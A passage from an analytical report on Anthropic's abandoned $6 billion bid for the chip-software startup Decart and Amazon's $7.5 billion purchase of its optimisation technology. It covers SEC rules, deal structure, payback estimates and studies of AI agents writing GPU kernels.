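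Audited accounts for Decart would have been a greater burden, particularly if the startup did not have them in a form accepted by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's Rule 3-05 requires such accounts when an acquisition is "significant", usually with a threshold of 20% on any one of three tests. In a registration statement such as an S-1, the threshold rises to 50% if the purchase has not yet closed, or closed no more than 74 days before the final prospectus. Even if Anthropic had closed the purchase on 8 September, it would have priced its IPO 71 days later, so the higher threshold would have applied.

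| Test | What the rule compares | Result for Decart |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | The price with the market value of the buyer's shares or, if they have no public market, its total assets | Above 50% only if Anthropic's total assets were below $12 billion |
| Assets | The total assets of the two companies | Probably below 4%, even if Anthropic's were only $12 billion |
| Income | The revenue and the profit or loss of the two companies, both of which must exceed the threshold | Revenue below 4%, so not met |

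For a company without publicly traded shares, the rule compares the price with total assets, normally those at the end of the last audited financial year, in this case 2025. The $6 billion price was only 0.6% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, far below any threshold, but the rule doesn't use that figure because it came from private investors. Anthropic was much smaller at the end of 2025. Under the usual 20% threshold, $6 billion would have been significant if its assets were below $30 billion, which is quite possible. They were almost certainly above $12 billion, since Anthropic had raised $13 billion in a single funding round in September 2025.

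On the income test, Decart's revenue was below $100 million a year, if Calcalist is right. Anthropic earned $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*) and another $1.38 billion in the third quarter.

Anthropic would probably not have needed Decart's audited accounts for the IPO. The SEC's rules made the purchase somewhat inconvenient but would not have blocked it. Competition law might have caused more delay. US law generally requires the parties to a purchase of this size to notify the authorities and wait 30 days before closing, so Anthropic would probably have marketed its shares while the Decart purchase was still pending.

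A company does not normally have to explain in its prospectus why it abandoned an acquisition that would have been small relative to its size. So even if the S-1 did not mention Decart at all, that would not favour any of the explanations.

The main problem with the IPO as an explanation is that Anthropic knew about it from the start. It had already submitted its confidential draft when the talks became public, and it still went through due diligence. The IPO can explain why Anthropic was cautious about the purchase, but something else probably changed between August and September. The company also made large commitments before its listing. It began signing its long-term data-centre leases about three weeks after turning Decart down.

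If the IPO had been the only obstacle, Anthropic could have returned to Decart once its shares were trading, but it had little chance to do so. By mid-October the press was reporting that Amazon wanted Decart, and Amazon announced its agreement four days after Anthropic's first day of trading.

### Could Anthropic get the same gains without buying Decart?

The Israeli papers Globes and Calcalist both raised the possibility that Anthropic had seen enough of Decart's technology to decide it could build something similar. Globes added that Anthropic might have found similar companies at a lower price. Calcalist's news report suggested that Anthropic could work with Decart without owning it, and The Next Web pointed out that a commercial agreement would cost less than an acquisition and would not have to be explained in a prospectus.

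Anthropic was well placed to do the work itself, since it had a new chip team and engineers who already did low-level optimisation. Buying Decart would have added 100 people faster than hiring them, but the $6 billion price came to $60 million per person.

Anthropic's talks with the chip designer MatX fit this explanation well, since they had reportedly turned from a purchase to a partnership. Within a few weeks, the press reported that Anthropic had considered and given up two purchases of similar size, with cooperation still possible in both cases. This could be a coincidence, but it suggests that Anthropic had become reluctant to make large acquisitions in general, because a problem specific to Decart or a quarrel with its founders would not explain the change in the MatX talks.

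There are two objections. Anthropic must have known in August that it could build kernels itself or ask for a licence, so these alternatives do not by themselves explain a change of mind. And no agreement between Anthropic and Decart had become public when Amazon announced its purchase.

Due diligence may answer the first objection. Anthropic began with Decart's claims of eightfold and hundredfold improvements, and could then have measured how much DOS added to Anthropic's own software. If the gain was, say, 10%, Anthropic could have concluded that DOS worked and was worth buying, but not for $6 billion when its own engineers might achieve most of that gain within a year. They would not have needed to copy Decart's methods, because most of the techniques that Decart has described publicly are well known. Copying would have carried legal risks, since companies in such talks usually sign confidentiality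 agreements.

The second objection is weaker. The source said only that cooperation was possible, and a few weeks later Amazon was negotiating for the software and the engineers Anthropic would have worked with.

### Which explanation has the most support?

The dispute over San Francisco has the best direct support, because it is the only explanation a newspaper attributed to people close to either company. Those people were all on Decart's side, though, and had an interest in giving this explanation. Anthropic probably did ask for the move, and the founders probably objected, but it is less certain that this alone ended the talks.

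The explanation that Anthropic did not need to own Decart ranks second. Nobody with knowledge of the talks has given it as the reason, but it fits the continued interest in cooperation, the outcome of the MatX talks and the skill of Anthropic's own engineers. The IPO ranks third. Its timetable is well documented and gave Anthropic a reason to avoid paying a premium, but the timetable was no surprise, and neither dilution nor the disclosure rules would have been much of an obstacle.

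The explanation that Decart's technology had a serious fault has the least support. It began as questions in a newspaper, and both the talk of cooperation and Amazon's purchase count against it. Calcalist mentioned an even more speculative idea, that Qatar's investment in Anthropic had complicated the purchase of an Israeli company, but offered no evidence for it.

These explanations are compatible, except for a serious fault, and some strengthen each other. A modest test result would have made Anthropic's own engineers look like a better alternative to buying Decart. It would also have made Decart's engineers a larger part of what Anthropic was paying for, so where they worked and how long they stayed would have mattered more. With an IPO a few weeks away, Anthropic had little time to settle a disagreement over those terms and a good reason not to pay extra to end it. Decart's founders,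 who believed they had a higher offer from Nvidia, may also have seen little reason to compromise.

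## What did Amazon buy?

Amazon agreed to buy the technology behind DOS and hire the people who built it. The deal does not include Decart's video models. The reported price of $7.5 billion is higher than Anthropic's reported offer. But according to the Israeli press, Amazon will pay it over several years, and much of it depends on the founders staying and the team meeting targets.

### Eleven weeks without a buyer

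After Anthropic withdrew, Decart tried to revive its talks with Nvidia, its other main bidder in August, but Nvidia declined. i24NEWS reported the attempt and the refusal in November without dating them or naming a source.

Amazon may have been interested in Decart by 10 August, when Calcalist named it, SpaceX and Nebius as interested parties. Simply Wall St's *Amazon.com (AMZN) Is Reportedly Weighing A Bid For Decart AI* (2026), a note for investors, listed the same three companies on 14 August, but it was probably repeating Calcalist's report. Serious talks seem to have begun later. Globes' *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition* (2026) reported that they lasted two months, which means they started in late September, about two weeks after Anthropic left.

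The Wall Street Journal revealed the talks on 11 October. Citing people familiar with the matter, it put the price at about $7 billion (Dina, 2026, *Amazon in talks to buy AI chip software startup Decart*). It said a deal could come soon if the talks didn't break down and no other buyer appeared. Wheatley (2026), in *Amazon in talks with AI startup Decart over possible $7B acquisition*, took this to mean within days, but the two sides took another six weeks to reach one.

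The caption of an i24NEWS video about a possible sale to Amazon gives a lower figure, $5.5 billion. The caption has no date and cites no source. The figure could be from an earlier offer, or from the same offer without some of the conditional payments. The Journal's figure has better support.

Nafea Bshara, the head of Annapurna Labs, led the negotiations for Amazon, according to sources cited in Globes's *Amazon nears deal to buy Decart for over $7b* (2026). Bshara was born in Haifa, co-founded Annapurna in 2011 and joined Amazon when it bought the startup for $375 million in 2015. In May, he had publicly vouched for Lucy's performance on Trainium3. Engineers in his division had worked with Decart since 2025, whereas Anthropic had to examine DOS from outside.

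Annapurna's Israeli origins may also have made it easier to agree on where Decart's staff would work. Sources close to Decart blamed that issue for the failure of the Anthropic talks. None of the reports on the Amazon deal mentions a demand to move. Dina describes Decart as based in San Francisco with a team in Tel Aviv, while Xinhua gives Tel Aviv as its base. If Decart was already officially headquartered in San Francisco, its disagreement with Anthropic was about moving staff rather than the headquarters.

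Amazon announced the deal on 23 November, after the parties had signed overnight. Globes had expected Amazon to present it at its re:Invent conference on 30 November.

### What the agreement covers

Amazon's announcement lists the proprietary technology behind DOS, the three founders, and their team of AI researchers and engineers. It gives no price or completion date, as 日本時事新聞's *アマゾン、AI新興Decartの最適化技術を買い取りへ 共同創業者3人と研究陣も移籍* (2026) reported.

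According to Dina, the person who gave Bloomberg the price said that the deal excludes Decart's AI models. Deutscher also reports that Lucy 2.5 and Oasis 3 are not part of the deal. This fits the announcement, which mentions only the optimisation technology.

Globes nevertheless wrote that Amazon would "acquire Decart". The difference matters because the buyer of a whole company also gets its contracts, cash, debts and legal disputes, while a buyer of technology can choose what to take. People in the industry often call a transaction like Amazon's a licence-and-hire deal, in which the buyer takes a startup's technology and staff without buying the company. Amazon, however, will own the technology rather than license it.

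The boundary between DOS and the models is unclear. For example, Amazon could reasonably want Lucy's sparse-attention algorithm for other models, but Lucy also depends on it. Neither company has published a list of the code and patents that will be transferred.

The number of people moving is also uncertain. Globes refers to "hundreds" of employees, well above the 100 or so in other reports. Amazon mentioned only founders, researchers and engineers, so sales and administrative staff may not be moving.

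### What happens to the rest of Decart?

Decart keeps Lucy and Oasis but loses its three founders and most of the people who could improve those models. It may still have much of the $300 million it raised in May. The company could hire a new team, sell the models or close them down, and the reports on the deal do not say which it intends.

Decart would need Amazon's permission even to keep the models running, because both run on DOS, software that Decart would no longer own. If Amazon licensed DOS to Decart, an online shop could probably keep using the current version of Lucy for virtual try-on. But somebody would have to fix faults and adapt the model to new chips, and the engineers who know how to do this would be at Amazon. Without those engineers, it would also be hard for Decart to continue its agreement to sell world models jointly with AWS.

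Amazon has not announced whether Decart's DOS licensing contracts with cloud providers and AI labs will move to Amazon, stay with Decart or end. If they move, some AI labs would depend on a competitor for software that works best when the supplier's engineers know the details of the customer's model.

Decart's investors are in a better position. The founders own about 64% of the company, and founders and employees together own about 70%, according to Globes. That leaves about 30% for investors, or $2.25 billion of a $7.5 billion price, about five times what they put in. The investors who paid $300 million for a stake in May would receive about $560 million for it. Nvidia was one of them, so it would profit from the sale of Decart's technology to a rival chip maker.

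These calculations assume that the whole price goes to shareholders and that every share receives the same amount. When a company sells its technology, the buyer pays the company, which can then distribute the money to its shareholders. But Amazon may pay part of the $7.5 billion directly to Decart's staff for staying, and investors would get none of that money.

### When does Amazon pay?

The sources agree fairly well on the price and less well on the form of payment:

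| Date | Source | Price | Form of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October | The Wall Street Journal, relayed by Dina | About $7 billion | Not given |
| 19 November | Globes | Over $7 billion | Cash and shares, with incentives tied to targets over five years |
| 23 November | Bloomberg, relayed by Dina | About $7.5 billion | Not given |
| 23 November | Calcalist, relayed by i24NEWS | $7.5 billion | Cash and shares in several instalments |
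| 23 November | Globes | More than $7.5 billion | Shares, dependent on targets over five years |

Globes first reported that Amazon would pay in cash and shares, but within four days it reported shares alone, without explaining the change. Calcalist also reported cash and shares, so that is more likely. Both newspapers report that Amazon will not pay everything at once.

According to Globes, the founders stand to share $4.8 billion, or 64% of $7.5 billion. They must stay at Amazon for five years to collect it all, and most of the money comes in the later years. Globes calls this an exceptionally long commitment, since startup founders often leave as soon as their contracts allow.

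Deferred payment makes the headline price larger than the value of the deal on the day it closes. Suppose that Amazon pays investors and employees their $2.7 billion at closing and pays the founders in fixed dollar amounts at the end of each year. (The actual schedule is not public.) A dollar due in the future is worth less than a dollar now, because the recipient could have invested it in the meantime. With a return of 8% a year, the payments would have these values:

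| Payment | Amount | Value at closing |
|---|---|---|
| At closing | $2.7 billion | $2.7 billion |
| After one year | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| After two years | $0.5 billion | $0.4 billion |
| After three years | $1.0 billion | $0.8 billion |
| After four years | $1.4 billion | $1.0 billion |
| After five years | $1.4 billion | $1.0 billion |
| **Total** | **$7.5 billion** | **$6.4 billion** |

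The conditions lower the value further. A one-in-five chance that the founders would lose the last two payments would reduce the expected value to about $6.0 billion. Amazon would pay nothing at signing and only $2.7 billion at closing.

If Amazon promises a fixed number of shares, waiting costs the founders less than it would with cash, because the shares can rise in the meantime. But the shares can also fall, and the founders cannot sell them until they receive them. If Amazon instead promises shares worth a fixed number of dollars on the day of payment, waiting costs the founders the same as it would with cash.

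This arrangement protects Amazon if DOS depends heavily on the engineers who tune it. In the example, if all three founders left after two years, Amazon would have paid them $1.0 billion, would not owe the other $3.8 billion, and would still own the software. The founders carry more of the risk, especially if the targets depend on things Amazon controls, such as the number of engineers it assigns to the work or the release date of its next chip. The targets are not public.

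Globes estimates that the founders could owe up to NIS 5.5 billion in Israeli tax, at a combined rate of up to 35%. It assumes that Amazon pays entirely in cash, although it reports in the same article that the deal is in shares, which would postpone the tax. It also seems to assume that the founders are selling their stakes in Decart. If Decart instead sells its technology and distributes the money, the company would normally owe tax on its own gain first, leaving less to distribute.

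### What Amazon wants for Trainium

Amazon said Decart's technology would help it "further optimize both its inference and custom silicon performance", Deutscher reports. Globes adds that Amazon will use the technology with Trainium and Inferentia, its chip for running finished models. Amazon aims to take business from Nvidia and AMD by offering customers more performance for their money.

According to Globes, Decart's software lets Amazon's chips produce more tokens for each kilowatt they use. This matters partly because the power supply often limits how many chips a data centre can hold, and a new grid connection can take years. If software made every chip in a 100-megawatt data centre produce 10% more tokens at the same power, Amazon would gain as much output as from another 10 megawatts of identical chips, without building anything.

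Decart's engineers could also influence the design of later chips. In September, Peter DeSantis, the Amazon executive responsible for AI models and custom chips, said the company designs its hardware using data from its own and its customers' real workloads instead of benchmarks (Amazon (2026)). Decart had spent a year finding out what slowed Trainium down in a demanding workload. Amazon says its earlier collaboration with Decart covered hardware as well as software.

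Amazon already had access to much of this expertise as a partner and customer. The events of August probably gave it a further reason to buy Decart, because it could have lost some of the best outside specialists on its own chip if Anthropic or Nvidia had bought the company. Owning Decart also lets Amazon assign those specialists to any customer's model, or its own, without negotiating a new contract each time. This explanation is an inference, since Amazon has not discussed the earlier bids.

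DeSantis also listed "better reinforcement learning" among the benefits. In reinforcement learning, a model is trained on its own attempts at a task, and faster inference produces those attempts sooner.

### Could Anthropic benefit anyway?

Anthropic runs Claude on a very large number of Amazon's Trainium chips, so it may get some of the gains it wanted from Decart without buying the company. This is an inference from how Anthropic and Amazon work together, and no report on the deal mentions such a benefit.

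Amazon could most simply get Decart's methods to Anthropic through the standard software for Trainium. If it built them into its compiler and its library of ready-made kernels, every Trainium customer would receive them with an update. Anthropic would gain most on new chips or model designs that its engineers had not yet tuned for, and least where they had already written better kernels by hand. Decart's engineers could also help with Claude directly, as Annapurna's already do.

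Amazon has good reasons to help because it owns shares in Anthropic and sells Trainium. It also uses Claude in its own products. Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025) reported that Claude was answering some of the questions people asked Alexa Plus, Amazon's voice assistant.

Anthropic would still benefit less than if it had owned DOS. Suppose Trainium chips made up 40% of Anthropic's computing capacity and the new software made them 10% more productive. Anthropic's total capacity would grow by 4%. If Anthropic had owned DOS and gained 10% on every make of chip, its total capacity would have grown by 10%. But Anthropic would pay nothing for the 4% unless Amazon raised its prices.

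Anthropic's competitors would get the same improvements. OpenAI had agreed to use Trainium by December 2025, according to the same Fortune article. Amazon also develops its own models, and DeSantis is responsible for both the models and the chips, so Amazon could give its models the newest methods first. The purchase slightly increases the supplier risk Anthropic described in its S-1, because Anthropic can no longer hire Decart as an independent specialist.

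### Will DOS still support Nvidia and Google chips?

Decart sold DOS partly as a way to move models between different manufacturers' chips. The Journal described this ability as increasingly important as companies competed for computing capacity, according to Dina. Amazon has less reason than Decart to offer it, because software that makes it easy to move a model from Nvidia to Trainium brings Amazon customers but can also help them leave.

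Amazon has not announced what it will do about the two other makes of chip, and its interests in them differ. AWS rents out large numbers of Nvidia GPUs and uses them itself, so faster kernels for those chips would save it money too. The announcement mentions inference separately from custom chips, so the work could include GPUs. Amazon might keep these improvements for AWS instead of licensing them to other cloud providers.

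Support for Google's TPUs is more likely to end, because Amazon doesn't offer them in its cloud and every improvement would help a direct competitor. Amazon could end it without canceling anything if the engineers stopped updating the TPU kernels. The existing kernels would keep working on today's chips but would be of little use on the next generation.

### Regulatory clearance

The deal was still awaiting regulatory clearance on 30 November, according to Peddie. The American rules on notifying the authorities of large mergers also cover purchases of technology, so Amazon cannot avoid them by buying Decart's technology without the company. If the deal was filed on the day it was announced, the usual 30-day waiting period would end around 23 December, and the deal could not close before then unless the authorities ended the wait early. If they asked for more information, closing would be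 delayed by months.

Regulators might ask whether Amazon would deny rival cloud providers and chip makers a tool they need. That objection is fairly weak because Decart has little revenue and there are many competing tools, some of them free. The delay matters more to Decart because, until the deal closes, Decart still employs its staff and Amazon does not have to pay the purchase price.

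## Was $6 billion a reasonable price?

The $6 billion price was ordinary for a team like Decart's by the standards of AI deals in 2026. Whether it was a good price for Anthropic depends on how much faster DOS would have run Claude than Anthropic's own software already did, which outsiders don't know.

### Premium, headcount and revenue

The price was about 50% above Decart's reported May valuation, as The Next Web calculated, and nearly twice its August 2025 valuation. The true premium was probably higher. A startup's valuation is the price of its newest shares multiplied by its total number of shares, but the newest shares usually carry rights that the others lack, such as earlier repayment if the company does badly. The other shares are therefore worth less, so the company is worth less than its valuation.

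If Decart had about 100 employees, Anthropic would have paid $60 million per employee. Globes later wrote of "hundreds" of employees, and with 300 the price would have been $20 million each. $60 million is about 124 times $485,000, the top annual salary in Anthropic's advertisement for chip engineers. But Anthropic had paid on this scale before. It bought Coefficient Bio for $400 million, and The Next Web put that team at fewer than ten people, which is more than $40 million each.

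The price is harder to express as a multiple of revenue. Bishop pointed out in October that Decart had not disclosed its revenue, and Calcalist estimated it only at several tens of millions of dollars a year. The price would be 200 times annual revenue if that revenue were $30 million, and 67 times if it were $90 million. Anthropic's own IPO valued it at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. $6 billion was far too much to pay for Decart's existing business, but Anthropic wanted the software for its own use, so only cheaper or more plentiful computing could justify the price.

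### How long would the savings take to repay the price?

A rough estimate of the benefit needs three numbers:

> annual saving = C × f × (1 − 1/s)

C is the buyer's yearly spending on computing, f is the share of that computing the software could improve, and s is the speedup on that share over the buyer's existing software. A job that took 100 hours then takes 100/s hours, which gives the term in brackets.

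Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, so C was about $40 billion a year. There is only indirect evidence for f. Serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that five operations took about 64% of the chips' time in production clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators, including 36% for attention alone. If Claude's workload is similar, better kernels for those five operations would affect 64% of one third of Anthropic's computing, which makes f about 0.2. It would be larger if the same kernels also helped with research and training.

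With f at 0.2 and a speed-up of 1.25, Anthropic would save $1.6 billion a year and recover the $6 billion in 3.75 years. Other values give very different answers. The table shows the number of years needed when C is $40 billion:

| Speed-up over Anthropic's own software (s) | f = 0.1 | f = 0.2 | f = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 77 | 38 | 19 |
| 1.05 | 32 | 16 | 7.9 |
| 1.10 | 17 | 8.3 | 4.1 |
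| 1.25 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 1.50 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

The wait shortens by a factor of four from the left column to the right and by a factor of 17 from the top row to the bottom, so the speed-up, s, matters most. It is also the hardest number for outsiders to estimate, because Anthropic keeps its kernels private. Suppose DOS ran a model 1.4 times as fast as the free software does. If Anthropic's kernels were already 1.3 times as fast as the free software, s would be 1.4 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.08, and Anthropic would take more than ten years to recover its money. If its kernels were also 1.4 times as fast, DOS would save it nothing. Decart's published multiples can't be used to estimate s, because none of them uses Anthropic's software as the baseline.

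The calculation also assumes that the advantage lasts. Suppose that Anthropic's engineers, working alone, would have closed half of the remaining gap every year. The savings would then be $1.6 billion in the first year, $0.8 billion in the second and $0.4 billion in the third, and would never total more than $3.2 billion. But if Anthropic's spending also doubled every year, the saving would stay at $1.6 billion a year. Its spending grew by more than 75% between the second and third quarters of 2026.

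To earn a 10% annual return on $6 billion, Anthropic would need to save $1.6 billion a year for about five years. To recover the price within two years, which seems prudent for a technology that changes this quickly, it would need a 1.6-times speed-up. Cohere's megakernel had roughly that lead over the free vLLM software, but Anthropic's engineers had probably left less room for improvement.

The shortage of chips in mid-2026 makes the purchase look better. With f at 0.2 and s at 1.25, DOS would free 4% of Anthropic's computing. If Anthropic could then do without short-term capacity that cost twice its average price, it would save $3.2 billion a year and recover its money in under two years. (The doubling is a guess. Anthropic has said only that this capacity costs "significantly more".)

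The benefit would be much greater if there were no capacity left to rent. If serving customers takes a third of all computing, an f of 0.2 is 60% of that third. Making that part run 1.25 times as fast would shorten the work for each answer by 12%, so the same chips could serve about 14% more requests. On yearly revenue of $68 billion, that could bring in about $9 billion more a year and repay the price in eight months. But the extra revenue would have to come from customers Anthropic would otherwise turn away. Anthropic was able to rent $5.0 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter, so the saving on rent is the more realistic measure.

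### What other buyers paid

The closest comparison is Nvidia's agreement with Poolside, which develops coding models. The agreement became public in August 2026, the same month as the Decart talks. According to The CODEW's *Startup Funding Watch* (2026), a blog that tracks technology deals, Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license Model Factory, Poolside's software and methods for building such models, and would offer jobs to 109 of Poolside's employees. That comes to $55 million per person, almost the same as for Decart. Nvidia got less for its money in one respect, because Poolside can still sell Model Factory to others and its three founders are staying. For another $1 billion, Nvidia bought about 8% of what remains of the company.

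The largest deal of this kind so far was also Nvidia's. In December 2025 it announced an agreement to license the chip startup Groq's technology and hire several of its executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross. The deal was worth $17 billion, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Meta instead bought a stake in June 2025, paying $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hiring its chief executive, Alexandr Wang.

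The startup Inception is at the other end of the range. It develops language models that use diffusion, the technique behind most image generators, to run faster than models such as Claude. Nvidia was in advanced talks in November to buy it for at least $500 million, according to The Information's *Nvidia Nears Acquisition of Diffusion AI Developer for More Than $500 Million*.

| Deal | Price | What the buyer gets | Legal form |
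|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Decart (abandoned) | $6 billion | The whole company | Acquisition |
| Amazon and Decart | $7.5 billion | DOS, the founders and their team | Purchase of technology, plus hiring |
| Nvidia and Poolside | $6 billion, plus $1 billion invested | Use of Model Factory, up to 109 employees, a small stake | Non-exclusive licence, hiring, investment |
| Nvidia and Groq | $17 billion | Use of chip technology, several executives | Non-exclusive licence, plus hiring |
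| Meta and Scale AI | $14.3 billion | 49% of the company, its chief executive | Minority investment, plus hiring |
| Nvidia and Hugging Face | $12.9 billion | The whole company | Acquisition |
| Nvidia and Inception (in talks) | At least $500 million | The whole company | Acquisition |

Anthropic's offer is well within this range. But the range is a weak guide to value, because Nvidia, which has far more cash than Anthropic, is the buyer in four of the seven deals. The comparison with Inception also shows that $6 billion was not the standard price for technology that makes AI run faster.

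### Why license the technology and hire the staff?

A licence-and-hire deal lets the buyer leave unwanted products, debts and lawsuits with the startup, which continues to exist. The startup can pass the licence fee on to its investors, as Poolside intends to do.

Such a deal can also be faster, because it can avoid the notification and waiting period for large purchases. Hiring people is not a purchase, and a non-exclusive licence normally does not count as one, since the owner can still use the technology and license it to others. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia was considering this structure for Reflection AI, a developer of open models, and that the structure could avoid a lengthy review.

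The US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny, Reuters reported in September, citing The New York Times. The department opened the investigation soon after the deal was announced and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Nvidia replied that Groq's story showed the American system "working as designed to promote innovation". Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, identifies the hiring of Ross as part of the arrangement under examination. The authorities can challenge a deal that harms competition even if the companies did not have to report it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of most of the startup Inflection's staff, together with a licence, amounted to a merger, and then cleared it.

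So far this has not discouraged buyers. The CODEW counted Poolside as Nvidia's third deal of this type, and the talks with Reflection AI came a month after the Groq investigation became public.

Licensing would have had a serious drawback for Anthropic, because a non-exclusive licence would have left Decart free to license DOS to Anthropic's competitors, and an exclusive one might have needed the same clearance as a purchase. Amazon chose to own the technology and accept the review. The choice of structure seems to have been difficult, since changes to it delayed the negotiations, according to a Calcalist report cited in *Amazon Nears $7.5 Billion Deal for AI Startup Decart* (Faisal, 2026).

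### Could AI models write the kernels instead?

AI agents can now do much of what Decart's engineers do. An agent writes a kernel, checks that the output is correct, times it on the chip and revises it, often hundreds of times. In July 2026 OpenAI said its model GPT-5.6 Sol had autonomously rewritten and optimised the kernels that serve OpenAI's models. In another post, the company said this happened "within a human-led process".

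Anthropic had seen the same development in its own hiring. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a test that the company has given to more than 1,000 applicants for its performance engineering team. Applicants speed up a program for a simulated accelerator that resembles a Google TPU. In 2025 Claude Opus 4 beat almost everyone who had taken the test within the four-hour limit. Hume, a lead on the team, wrote a harder version with a two-hour limit, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best score by a human, who had relied heavily on Claude. Hume then replaced the test with puzzles in a strange, tiny programming language, because tasks resembling the real job had become too easy for the model.

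People with unlimited time still did substantially better than Claude on the original test. Opus 4.5 stopped after less than an hour, concluding that memory bandwidth made further progress impossible. When Hume told it what speed was achievable, it found the trick it had missed.

That was in January 2026, and the models have improved greatly since. In *ForgeKernel* (November 2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 design kernels and Claude Opus 5 write them. These kernels matched or beat the best available ones, mostly from expert-written libraries, in 25 of 29 test cases on Nvidia chips, and were 10% faster on average. That average uses the best run in each case, so a typical run would do somewhat worse. Chen and colleagues also write that even a simple agent loop now beats human experts on many operations.

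Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *D2K-Bench*, measured how much experts can still add. They gave five models 26 kernel-writing tasks on Nvidia's B200, once with the task alone and once with a written explanation of the ideas behind an expert's kernel, but without the expert's code. A score of 1 is the speed of the first working kernel that Claude Fable 5 produced. These are the results for the three strongest models:

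| | Without expert guidance | With expert guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| Experts' own kernels | 2.33 | – |

GPT-6 Astra beat the experts without help. The explanations still made its kernels 24% faster, compared with 67% for Opus 4.8's and 53% for GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Other experiments also suggest that a little human direction helps an agent a lot, as Hume's hint helped Opus 4.5. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) first built an agent that worked alone, with profiling tools, documentation and a memory of earlier lessons. After 62 hours and $660 in usage fees, its attention kernel ran at half the speed of FlashAttention-3, the expert-written standard for Nvidia's Hopper chips. They then gave a general coding agent few special tools but had a person ask it short questions, such as whether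 a limit it reported came from the hardware or from its own design. The final kernels ran 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention-3 and 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4, its successor for newer chips. The person wrote no code and sent 162 messages, most of them a sentence or two long, while the agent made 11,500 tool calls.

Results from a 2026 contest for AI-written kernels were less consistent. Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* that their agents did better with expert direction than without it on every kernel they entered. The SyFI team won one of the fully autonomous categories and came second in the corresponding category that allowed human direction (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*). No human on the team wrote any kernel code for either entry.

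Decart's advantage should last longest on unfamiliar hardware. *KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on Arm processors, where the best one reached only 0.70 times the speed of Arm's hand-tuned kernels. On Arm's newest matrix instructions, which work differently from the older ones, the agents' kernels were far slower than the experts'. Agents could struggle on Trainium too, since models have seen much less code for it than for Nvidia's GPUs. But *KernelShift* allowed each agent only 40 tool calls, compared with 11,500 in the attention project. And ForgeKernel did better on Huawei's Ascend 910C, another chip with relatively little public code, than on Nvidia's GPUs. On the eight hardest operations in a public benchmark, its kernels were 25% faster on average than the best previous entries.

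A good result on a single kernel does not guarantee a fast production system. In July, Yang and colleagues tested six agents on operations taken from real services. The best unaided agent reached about 11% of the hardware's limit, and none matched the kernels already in use. However, a specialised agent with a large library of optimisation knowledge outperformed the hand-tuned kernels for attention.

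Most of these results appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn, but Anthropic could test its newest models before anyone else. Its managers had good reason to expect that s would shrink, because Claude was making their engineers faster at the work Anthropic would have bought Decart to do. Trying Claude on this work was also cheap. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports that general coding agents produced leading B200 kernels after about 1.9 billion tokens, which would cost $19,000 at $10 per million tokens.

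### Buying, building or paying for a contract

The best argument for buying Decart was its staff. Human direction still improves what the models write, and few engineers know where to look when a Trainium chip or a TPU is slow. Hume's test had helped Anthropic hire dozens of performance engineers over two years, so Decart's staff would have enlarged the team considerably. Hume says Anthropic still needs more strong engineers, whose work has moved towards difficult debugging, system design and checking correctness. Models are less good at these tasks, which are also harder to test for in an interview. A team that has already proved itself on real chips is therefore worth more than one would estimate from its salaries.

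Ownership would also have given Anthropic exclusive use of DOS, but keeping it from competitors was probably worth little. Most of the techniques Decart has described are public, and OpenAI was already using its own model to rewrite its kernels. OpenAI could still have used software that works on several makes of chip, because, as Doan and colleagues noted, it increasingly relies on hardware from a mix of suppliers, as Anthropic does. Dina took the reported interest of Nvidia, SpaceX and Amazon as a sign that efficiency had become "a strategic asset in its own right".

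A contract with Decart would have been far cheaper than buying it. Decart's customers together paid it less than $100 million a year, if Calcalist's estimate is right. A contract worth $100 million a year would have at least doubled that revenue, and $6 billion would have paid for 60 years of such a contract. Anthropic could also have ended the contract once kernels written by its own engineers or by Claude were as good as Decart's. The main drawback would have been the risk of exposing secrets about Claude, since Decart also worked for other AI labs.

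Anthropic would have taken longer to build the software itself, but its engineers were doing much of this work anyway. The cheaper options were better unless due diligence showed a speed-up of about 1.25 times or more over Anthropic's own kernels that was likely to last several years. Based on the gains measured from good kernels in well-tuned systems, such a result was possible but unlikely, so $6 billion was probably too much for Anthropic, even though it was a normal price for such a team.

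### What Amazon's higher price shows

Amazon's $7.5 billion is $1.5 billion more than Anthropic's reported offer, but the two sums are not directly comparable. Amazon will pay much of its price over five years, and on the illustrative schedule in the previous section, that price was worth $6.0 billion to $6.4 billion at closing. Faisal, relaying Calcalist, says the founders also agreed not to start a competing business, which a buyer would pay extra for. Anthropic would have paid mostly in shares. If the contract had priced those shares at Anthropic's May valuation, the package would have been worth about $8.8 billion at the IPO price, so the deal it turned down may have been the more expensive one.

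DOS may also be worth more to Amazon than to Anthropic. Amazon has many Trainium customers who lack kernel specialists, so both C and s could be larger. The company that expects the largest benefit usually wins an auction, so the winning price is weak evidence of what the other bidders should have paid.

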